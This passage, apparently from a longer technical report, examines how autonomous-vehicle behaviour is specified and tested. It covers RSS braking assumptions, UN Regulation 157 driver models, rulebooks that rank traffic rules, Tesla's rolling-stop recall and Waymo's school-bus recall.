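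Only 0.15 per cent of the cases in Los Angeles were safety-critical. Such data can show what drivers usually do, but contain little evidence about the rare emergency stops that b_max is supposed to cover. Fitting the formula to the distances drivers normally keep would also copy their habit of driving too close, as would training a network on their driving.

Sometimes a value comes from a convention. For an analysis of German motorway traffic, *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) set the rear car's minimum braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance would roughly match *halber Tacho*, the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the chosen values give about 48 metres, compared with 50 under the rule. The paper states this reason, so readers can tell that the figure was not measured from any car's brakes.

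### A competent and careful human driver

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) takes a different approach in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive on motorways while a person remains ready to take over. In June 2022, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted amendments that raised the permitted speed to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

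Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum following distance for each speed. At 60 km/h, a passenger car must stay 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. At higher speeds, national rules apply. The table does not list the assumptions behind its figures, but RSS can show what its distances imply. With the response time, acceleration and front-car braking from the earlier example, 27 metres is enough only if the rear car brakes at about 4.7 m/s² or more.

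After another driver cuts in, the regulation requires the automated car to restore its following distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency. This reduces the safety margin for a few seconds in return for smoother traffic.

The regulation also defines which cut-ins the car must survive. The sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision must exceed

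**v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s**

where v_rel is the difference in speed between the cars. Time to collision is how long they would take to meet if neither changed speed. The first part is what a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, so it must avoid a car that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead.

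An annex gives guidance on which crashes a "competent and careful" human driver could prevent. It contains two computer models of such a driver, which an approval authority can compare with an ADS in simulated cut-ins. The models also cover a vehicle that leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, and a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in | When the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | When the two cars' predicted movements indicate a risk |
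| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk, up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one |
| Hardest braking by the other car | No fixed limit in the table of factors | 7 m/s² |

In a cut-in, model 1 brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Neither model steers around an obstacle. The braking values assume a road friction of 1.0 (excellent grip), although the annex allows testers to add parameters such as a slippery surface. Model 1 also does not directly account for how fast the other car moves sideways. In the 1.15 seconds before model 1 brakes, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 metres, while one swerving at 2 m/s moves 2.3 metres and may already be in front.

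### The driver models in real near misses

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested whether these models behave like competent drivers. They took 38 cut-ins from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, a driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

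Model 1 braked in 34 events, and in 27 of them it braked later than the human. Its median delay across the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three, each time after the other car had moved sideways quickly. Model 2 had no crashes and braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events, it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away.

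The first result is more worrying for safety. If the benchmark driver crashes where a real person did not, the authority may class the event as unpreventable and accept an ADS that also crashes there. A benchmark driver that brakes at every small drift causes the opposite problem, because it can set a standard for an ADS that no careful human could meet.

The sample is small and selective. It excludes drivers who were distracted or who steered to safety, and all the events happened in the United States. It also excludes crashes, which could make the drivers look better than they were, but the effect is probably small because only 3 of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average or below average than to "competent and careful". If so, a good model should have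 braked earlier than these drivers, which makes model 1's delay harder to justify.

Because the regulation's numbers are public, the researchers could run the models on real events and trace the crashes to two design choices: a fixed delay and a trigger based only on position.

### Rain, ice and worn brakes

An assumption can be wrong even when it is stated as a number. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why a car might brake less well than its developers assumed, including ice, a downhill slope, a bend, worn tyres, and wet or overheated brakes. The car in front may brake better than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres.

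The difference in braking between the two cars matters most. If snow limits both cars in the example to 2 m/s² for braking and acceleration, the safe distance falls to about 20 metres, because the front car also slides a long way. But if the front car is on a cleared track and brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car stays on snow, the distance rises to more than 95 metres. A single measurement of the road's average friction would not show this difference.

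Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances for a range of braking abilities at 25 m/s (90 km/h). On a good surface, where the front car brakes at up to 1 g and the rear car at 0.6 g or more, RSS requires about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can manage only 0.05 g, RSS requires 695 metres. No one would accept a car that stayed 695 metres back on a dry summer day, so a single worst-case number is impractical.

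Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop this idea into "micro-ODDs", which divide the ODD into many small regions, each with its own limits. One region might cover flat, dry motorway and another a steep road with patches of ice. Developers can prove that the following distance is safe within each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. It could switch early, for example before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather.

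The proof then depends on the car choosing the right region. Koopman and colleagues concede that this might look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it makes the uncertainty easier to manage. This helps because developers can measure how often a car misjudges the road surface, but not how often an unnamed assumption is false. The approach does not help if the road freezes or the surface changes after the car has begun to brake.

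In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a driving simulator. Every two seconds, an AI model uses images to classify the road ahead as dry, wet or snowy, and the system then adjusts its RSS limits on braking, steering and following distance. In one set of tests, the car ahead braked hard to a stop under three combinations of weather and light, at six speeds from 40 to 90 km/h, and each case was run three times.

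The adaptive system succeeded in all 54 runs. A version with limits fixed for a dry road succeeded in 44, including only 9 of the 18 on snow. On snow, it mostly failed by leaving its lane, because it braked and steered harder than the tyres' grip allowed. Rear-end collisions were less common because its following distance was usually long enough in these tests. Tests that checked only the distance to the car ahead would therefore have missed most of the harm from the false friction value.

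This is strong evidence for adapting the limits, but the simulator made the road surface easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues trained the image model on scenes from the same simulator and matched the friction values to its three surfaces. The model still misclassified the surface in about 6 of 1,056 test images. At one classification every two seconds, that rate would produce roughly ten errors an hour, although many might be brief or make the car more cautious than necessary. Real roads also have conditions that fall between the three categories, such as black ice that looks wet.

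*SafeCast* (2025) estimates limits on acceleration and braking from how surrounding traffic has moved. These estimates could reflect local conditions that a camera misses, but gentle braking in the past is little evidence of how hard a driver could brake.

Neither approach detects worn brakes, since *VLM-CASE* treats the car's mechanical braking limit as fixed. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could brake occasionally to check that its brakes still perform as assumed. They acknowledge that making such tests practical would take much more work. Braking hard enough to measure the true limit would also surprise the driver behind.

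## Which rule gives way: Tesla's rolling stops and ranked driving rules

A developer can specify a trade-off precisely and still settle it in a way that the authorities reject. From October 2020, Tesla's software let some of its cars pass stop signs without stopping when seven conditions were met. Those conditions are public because Tesla recalled the software in January 2022 and had to explain it to NHTSA.

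The "rolling stop" function was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Despite its name, FSD Beta was a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise at all times, so it was not an ADS. Its designers still had to decide when another aim should take priority over a driving rule.

### Seven conditions for not stopping

At an all-way stop, every road into the intersection has a stop sign and drivers take turns. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's own account, a car could roll through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if:

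1. the driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. it had sufficient visibility on the approach; and
7. every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

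If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The driver had to choose the "Assertive" profile over "Chill" or "Average", according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles*.

The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function, but agreed to disable it through a software update. The stated risk was that entering an intersection without a complete stop could make a collision more likely. State traffic laws also require drivers to stop completely at a stop sign.

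This is unusually direct evidence of a flaw in a specification. Tesla wrote that the function "is designed to" let the car through without stopping, and it listed no malfunction or sensor limit as a cause. It is less certain that the flaw was hazardous. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view and "no cars or pedestrians". The conditions in the filing were looser, allowing almost three times that speed and excluding only *moving* cars. Read literally, they let a Tesla roll through while another driver who had already stopped was about to set off.

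Two of the conditions also depended on what the car detected. A full stop gives the software and the supervising driver more time to notice a cyclist they have missed, so the function removed a safeguard when the car detected no need for it. In return, rolling through at 5.6 mph saved less than two seconds compared with stopping, assuming gentle braking and acceleration of 1.5 m/s². The lack of known crashes over 15 months is some evidence that the risk was small, but the filing does not give the number of rolling stops, and human drivers were supervising.

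Writing the trade-off down probably made the flaw easier to fix, though it did not make the trade-off acceptable. Tesla first met NHTSA about the function on 10 January 2022 and decided on the recall ten days later. No one had to reconstruct the rule from crash data, as investigators did after the Tempe crash.

In February 2023, after the earlier recall, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, partly because they could still fail to come to a complete stop, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla had already withdrawn the rolling-stop function by then. Since cars could roll past stop signs with or without that function, a bystander could not have told whether the developers had intended it.

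### Rules with scores and ranks

Tesla used a list of conditions to settle one conflict at one kind of intersection. A driverless car faces far more conflicts than anyone could list, so some developers rank the rules instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the supplier Aptiv, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

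Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible course of events a score of zero or more. Zero means the car complies fully, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to score how long the car speeds, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. If the rule gave all speeding the same score of 1, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash will at least reduce its speed.

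The rules are arranged in a *pre-order*, a ranking that can give two rules the same rank or leave open which matters more. If rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must still rank at least as high as C.

The ranking of rules produces a ranking of plans. If r(x) is the score of plan x under rule r, then:

**x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).**

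A plan may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. When every rule ranks above or below every other, this works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

In a rulebook, therefore, no gain on a lower-ranked rule can make up for breaking a higher-ranked one. In the invented Uber example, one struck pedestrian counted as much as 20 rear-end collisions, so more than 20 rear-end collisions would outweigh one struck pedestrian. In a rulebook that ranks collisions with people first, no number of hours saved can justify hitting someone. The same applies to rules further down the list, where crossing a line by a few centimetres can outweigh an hour's delay.

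### A van beside a solid line

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, and the car can't pass it without crossing the solid line that separates the lane from the oncoming one. Drivers must not cross this line, but the oncoming lane is empty as far as the car's sensors can detect. The car can wait or cross, and the developers have chosen three rules. For lane-keeping, they measure the greatest distance the car goes over the line, a measure also used in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

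| Rule | Score for waiting | Score for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk (seconds spent dangerously close to another road user) | 0 | 0 |
| Lane-keeping (metres over the line) | 0 | 1 |
| Progress (seconds of delay in the next minute) | 60 | 5 |

If collision risk ranks first, lane-keeping second and progress third, the plans tie on collision risk, and the car waits because waiting scores better on lane-keeping. It never compares the delays. The scores are the same a minute later, so it keeps waiting, and if the van has broken down, it will wait until somebody intervenes. If the developers swap lane-keeping and progress, the car chooses to cross.

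The zeros in the first row depend on a threshold below which a risk counts as zero. Entering the oncoming lane always adds some risk, because a motorcycle could come round a bend. Suppose the developers scored the estimated probability of a collision instead, and got one in a million for crossing and one in ten million for waiting. The car would then wait, however they ranked the other two rules. If they thought waiting was riskier, because a stationary car could be hit from behind, the car would cross. The lower rules can affect the outcome only if someone sets a threshold, and setting it is itself a trade-off between safety and progress.

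Censi and colleagues avoid the endless wait in their example of a blocked lane. They rank a rule against being blocked first, above lane-keeping and clearance from obstacles, and leave the order of those two open. Waiting is therefore always the worst plan. If the developers rank lane-keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past the obstacle inside its lane, and if they rank clearance higher, it crosses the line. A less drastic fix for the van example would be to add a rule against staying blocked for more than, say, two minutes and rank it above lane-keeping. The car would wait at first, as many people would, and then go round.

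### Finding the endless wait before the car exists

ISO 21448 leaves open how to specify behaviour. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021), which works from the standard's 2019 predecessor, proposes using a rulebook as the functional specification. Developers verify the car in known scenarios by scoring its trajectories against the rules. Scores from test drives can also reveal problems in unforeseen situations, since repeated violations of the clearance rule should show up long before a collision.

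Collin and colleagues give an example similar to the one above. A car's rules rank clearance first, then lane-keeping, then time to goal, and the car meets a parked car on two roads that differ only in width. On the wider road, the best plan passes the parked car within the lane, but on the narrower one it "stops indefinitely". Collin and colleagues call this a logical consequence of the specification and suggest that developers who do not want it revise the ranking or the scores. Developers could, for instance, require less clearance at low speed so that the car can creep past.

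Developers can do all this on paper, before they have written any planning software. The specification is at fault if the ranking puts the wrong plan first, and the implementation is at fault if the ranking puts the right plan first but the car follows another. Few methods separate the two kinds of fault so clearly. However, the example assumes that the car has perfect information about its surroundings, and it works only because somebody thought of the narrow road.

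Collin and colleagues argue that applying one rulebook to every scenario saves developers from writing separate requirements for each and keeps the car's decisions consistent, because a preference for safety over comfort "does not suddenly change" when the scenario does. That is plausible for safety and comfort, but much less so for lane-keeping and progress, as the van example shows.

### How people rank the rules

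In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested an expert ranking of 14 driving rules against people's judgements. They showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The study covered 92 scenarios and 1,682 pairs. The experts had not seen the drivers' answers when they ranked the rules. Their ranking agreed with the majority in 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could compare. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right.

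Participants also disagreed with one another. The median participant matched the majority view in 84.1 per cent of pairs, so a rulebook that matched it in 79 per cent was not far behind a typical individual.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same judgements to test whether one ranking is enough. They sorted 19 rules into seven groups, because 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. One fixed ranking of the groups matched the majority in about 81 per cent of pairs. When an algorithm reordered the groups for each scenario, keeping the safety-critical rules on top, agreement rose to between 85 and 86 per cent. They scored the rankings on the same judgements they used to choose them, so the real gain may be smaller.

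In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the fixed ranking, swerving to restore the clearance was the better choice, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. The clearance rule did not account for who had reduced the distance.

The way developers measure a violation also affects which plan is preferred. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, instead of its whole body, the preferred plan changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. A car that moves partly over the line to pass a van might violate the whole-body version of the rule but comply with the centre version.

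Neither study settles what to do about the van, because Helou and colleagues had no rule for progress and Chang and colleagues excluded theirs because of limitations in the data. The scenarios also had no stop signs, so none of the judgements were about rolling stops.

### Rankings that change with the situation

Salem and colleagues argue for documenting scenarios, and their argument counts against a fixed rulebook, which ranks lane-keeping above progress without recording the situations its makers had in mind. Someone who chooses that ranking may be picturing a busy road and a short delay, but it still applies on an empty road behind a van that will never move.

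Supporters of rulebooks can reply that the ranking may vary. Chang and colleagues suggest, for example, that an ambulance on duty could put progress above staying on the correct side, and that a car with weakened brakes should rank clearance higher. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), the rulebook becomes active only when a separate module detects a situation that permits an exception. A coefficient between 0 and 1 then sets the weight of each level of rules while the car learns to drive. Manas and colleagues describe another approach in their survey, which keeps a base rule such as "do not cross a solid line" and adds a layer of exceptions, one of which lets the car cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle.

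These proposals answer much of the criticism, because people can read and dispute a named exception. But they add the assumption that the car can recognise when an exception applies. An unloading van and one queuing for a traffic light may look the same from behind, and going round the queuing one takes the car into oncoming traffic at an intersection.

Something like this seems to have happened at the robotaxi company Zoox. On 26 August 2025, one of its vehicles made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped there in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox searched its records and by early December had found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. None led to a collision. Zoox recalled the software on 332 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025) and had updated them all by 19 December.

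Zoox gave several causes: "mislabeled double parked vehicles", unexpected changes of route, and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Mislabelling is a performance insufficiency, although it could cause harm only because a rule let the car cross the line for a double-parked vehicle. The attempts to keep intersections clear point more directly to a conflict between rules, in which not blocking other traffic took priority over staying in lane. "Poorly executed" suggests that Zoox stood by that priority and blamed the way the car carried out the manoeuvre. The filing does not show how Zoox ranks its rules, so the evidence for a specification insufficiency is weaker than in Tesla's case.

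### Assertive driving as a design choice

Waymo has deliberately changed its cars to give more priority to making progress. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He argued that overly passive vehicles disrupt traffic. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, also spoke to a regular passenger who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

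Ludwick's example of a trade-off was a blocked lane. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not obstruct traffic either, so a human stuck behind a delivery truck would go round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This is easier to justify than Tesla's rolling stops, because a car stuck behind a truck will break a rule whatever it does, while a car can stop at a stop sign without breaking any other rule. Waymo's cars later faced a similar conflict between two duties at stopped school buses.

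Other behaviour is harder to justify in this way. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make a U-turn beside a sign that prohibited it. A pedestrian said a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. One resident had heard from a friend that one rolled through a stop, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these resulted from the new priorities and which were errors.

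Waymo reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. This suggests that the cars are safe overall, but it does not isolate the effect of the change. To measure that effect, Waymo would have to compare crashes and near misses before and after the change.

### Who should decide

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while states and cities write most of the rules for driving them. When software drives, a decision to roll through a stop sign falls under both sets of rules. NHTSA treated Tesla's decision as a safety defect in the vehicle. The San Bruno police could not issue a ticket for the U-turn, because California did not yet allow them to cite a car without a driver.

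California does regulate what developers may specify. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) quotes a state rule under which manufacturers must certify that their autonomous vehicles comply with traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. The rule in effect ranks safety above the law and the law above everything else. It would permit a car to swerve across a double line to avoid a fallen cyclist, but not to roll through a stop to save two seconds. Passing a delivery truck is less clear, since a developer would have to show that waiting is dangerous or that the law requires the car to keep traffic moving.

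Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (four of the seven main contributors work at Waymo) base their concept of good driving, "Drivership", on what road users expect of one another. They distinguish *empirical* expectations, about what others will do, from *normative* expectations, about what others ought to do, and add *furtherance* expectations, about behaviour that could improve traffic in future. Drivership rests mainly on normative expectations. The distinction helps to explain how rolling through a stop sign differs from going round a stuck truck. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so people may expect it, but far fewer would say that a car ought to do it. Going round a stuck truck may satisfy both empirical and normative expectations.

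Normative expectations can still be hard to establish. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself and dislikes waiting behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street, yet she does not entirely trust the car to judge when rolling is safe. A developer could cite her to support a specification that allows rolling stops or one that requires full stops.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists about an automated car that is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a slow cyclist. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first, but their view of legal compliance depended on the context. All of them worked on automated vehicles or related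 research, so their answers do not show what cyclists or other drivers would accept.

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations, based on public discussion, set the priorities between conflicting rules, with developers filling in what the regulations leave open. If developers only rank previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new ones at the very bottom, they provably cannot reverse any strict preference the regulator has set. Singapore has taken a step in this direction with a technical reference that, according to Collin and colleagues, recommends a hierarchy of rules for such dilemmas.

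If a public ranking had placed full stops above progress, Tesla could not have defended its rolling stop. But a ranking alone would still leave developers much discretion, because they would choose how to score each violation and which risks to count as zero. One of Censi and colleagues' examples is a ranking under which the car hits an object in its lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, because it would be at fault only for hitting the vehicle. That priority also limits the developer's liability, and the car's passengers might object to it even if the people in the oncoming vehicle welcomed it.

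## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a conflict between two aims. The cars were supposed to remain stopped for a school bus with its signals on, but also to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Both aims are sensible and neither was new, but the conflict became apparent only after Waymo changed another part of the software.

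### How the car talked itself out of waiting

Waymo's explanation amounts to four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The ADS predicted what the vehicles around it intended to do.
3. From these predictions, it concluded that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It drove on to get out of the way.

The software already had features for not impeding priority vehicles. But a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions, and after that the ADS sometimes reached the conclusion in step 3 when it should have kept waiting.

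The old requirement roughly assumed that "the ADS will not conclude that it is in the way of a bus that is loading children". Under the earlier prediction method, this was apparently true often enough that nobody noticed the assumption. In van Lamsweerde's handbrake example, the assumption failed because the designers had overlooked something from the start. In Waymo's case, its own engineers made the assumption false by changing a component without changing the text of the requirement.

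The remedy suggests that the illegal but crash-free passes resulted from a specification insufficiency as well as from wrong predictions, which are a performance insufficiency. According to Waymo, the updated ADS no longer puts "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" ahead of staying stationary for the bus. The earlier software must therefore have put the two aims in the wrong order, at least in these situations.

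That order of priorities would have been dangerous even with perfect predictions. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi that is waiting for a school bus. The robotaxi is in fact blocking the ambulance, and a rule that puts clearing the road first would send it past the children. The new predictions probably made the conflict much more frequent, but they did not create it. This is fairly direct evidence of a specification insufficiency, although Waymo has not published how the ADS weighed the two aims or whether the company also corrected the predictions.

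### The recall and the school district's count

Waymo's filing covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which the company owned. The best outside record of their behaviour comes from Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses film passing cars. The table shows the Austin Independent School District's running count alongside Waymo's chronology.

| Date | Event | Passes counted in Austin since August |
|---|---|---|
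| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly | |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the conflict | |
| 29 and 30 October | The district demands a fix; a Waymo safety committee decides on one | 12 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the fleet in stages | |
| 20 November | The district asks Waymo not to drive at pick-up and drop-off times | 19 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 20 |
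| 14 January 2026 | The district reports further passes | 24 |

The figure of 12 comes from NewsNation's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the figure of 24 from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) gives a lower total of 23 for January.

Waymo attributed 12 citations to the conflict, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It said the car's sensors, and its ability to detect and avoid people, were fully functional as it passed the buses. These abilities lower the risk but don't remove it, because a child can step out from in front of a bus with very little warning. In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD described a car that drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was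 still in the road.

Waymo's figure of 12 citations leaves out at least eight that the district recorded. According to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district's police had cited Waymo 20 times by early December. Waymo may not have finished analysing the remaining citations, or it may have decided that they had other causes.

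Some passes may also predate the problem Waymo described. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the start of the count to the first week of classes in August, weeks before the broad deployment. Waymo's engineers found the conflict while analysing "increased rates" of such passes, which implies that some occurred before the increase.

It is also unclear whether the event that alerted NHTSA was Waymo's first known event. On 22 September, a robotaxi in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened its investigation based on a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's first known event has the same date, but Waymo described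 a car that slowed to 5 mph and said its own monitoring had found the event. Nobody has confirmed that the two are the same incident.

### Keeping the cars on the road during the fix

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were boarding or leaving buses. Restricting the function in this way is one of the remedies in ISO 21448. In its November letter, the district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week and said that five had happened since Waymo assured it in writing on 5 November that updates were in place.

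On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would pause operations at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later, but the company kept operating its vehicles. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Shepardson (2025) reports in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo believed its updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

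The safety board had also looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. This common comparison is reasonable for estimating overall risk but less useful for deciding whether to pause for a few hours a day, because the pause would have burdened Waymo and its passengers, while the risk fell on children who had no part in the decision. Before January, the case for a pause was also stronger than it may have looked, because it did not depend on knowing the cause. Restricting hours protects children whether the cause is conflicting requirements, a sensor that fails to detect the bus or human error.

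### Tests that could have exposed the conflict

Waymo's filing does not describe the tests the company ran before the August release. Several kinds of test could have exposed the problem, and the cheapest of these can be done without a car.

Developers can compare their requirements in pairs and look for situations in which two of them require incompatible manoeuvres. A specification with 200 requirements contains 19,900 pairs, so a team would need to narrow the search, for example to pairs that apply to the same object. School buses would stand out in such a search because the car must wait for them but must also not hold them up.

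An automated reasoner like the one Salem and colleagues used could detect this conflict if somebody entered a scene in which both requirements applied. Engineers might leave that scene out because it seems impossible, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to drive away. In an obstacle analysis, they would instead ask how the ADS could classify itself as impeding a stopped school bus. Possible causes include a wrong prediction and a second priority vehicle, such as the ambulance above.

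In a second test, testers would simulate a bus with its stop arm out, overwrite the car's prediction so that the bus falsely appears about to pull away, and check whether the car stays where it is. They wouldn't need to know why the predictor might make this mistake. If the two aims were already in the wrong order of priority before August, the earlier software would also have failed this test, and Waymo could have corrected the order before any child was exposed to the fault.

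The third option is to replay recordings of earlier school bus encounters through the old and new software and compare the results. Here the pass criterion matters a great deal. A developer might check only that the car stops within *t* seconds, which looks like this in the notation of the zebra crossing formula:

**G (car first detects a school bus with active signals → F≤t car stands still)**

A car that stops for one second and then drives past the children satisfies this formula. The test also has to check that the car keeps waiting:

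**G (car stands still for the bus → car stands still U signals are off)**

The symbol U means "until". Many of the recalled cars would have satisfied the first formula but violated the second. A simulation that ended as soon as the car stopped would also have missed the defect. Developers would still have to add lawful exceptions to the second formula, such as when a bus driver waves the car on.

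Replays are limited because recorded traffic doesn't react to the simulated car, and old recordings contain only situations the fleet has already encountered. But a replay would show the car's decision to set off again before either limit mattered much.

Road tests just before the 20 August release would probably have been less informative, because much of that driving would have fallen in the school holidays, when few buses stop for children. A team that schedules its testing by mileage could drive a very long way in July without encountering a situation where this requirement applies.

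Monitoring after release found the problem, but slowly. Waymo's first known event came about a week after the broad deployment. Waymo decided to install an urgent fix 38 days after that event, and the last car had it after 56 days. An alarm that counted every pass of an extended stop arm, and halted the rollout when the rate rose, could have shortened the delay.

Injecting the false belief is the most convincing of these methods because it tests the order of the two aims separately from the quality of the predictions. It also remains useful after the next change to the predictor. With a written ranking of the kind described in the previous section, the testers would have known which result to expect.

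### A remote agent answers "No"

By January 2026, Waymo had installed the fix in every affected car. But on 12 January, one of these cars passed a stopped school bus in Austin after requesting help from a human. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

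Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a human elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. While the Waymo car waited, another car went by in the eastbound lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

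Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers often break this rule. However, the Waymo car had already done what the law required, and then passed the bus because of a wrong answer.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have looked at a poor image, clicked the wrong button, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. The question may also have contributed, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could therefore have meant "this is a school bus, but I can't see any lights". Two separate questions, each with a third option of "I can't tell", would have made this misunderstanding less likely.

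Whatever the agent's reason, the car's behaviour was safe only if the answer was true. Waymo has not published how its ADS combines an agent's answer with its own evidence, but in this case a single "No" was followed by a pass. How much a "No" should count depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability, before the car asks, that the signals are active, and let e be the agent's error rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

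**p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)·(1 − e))**

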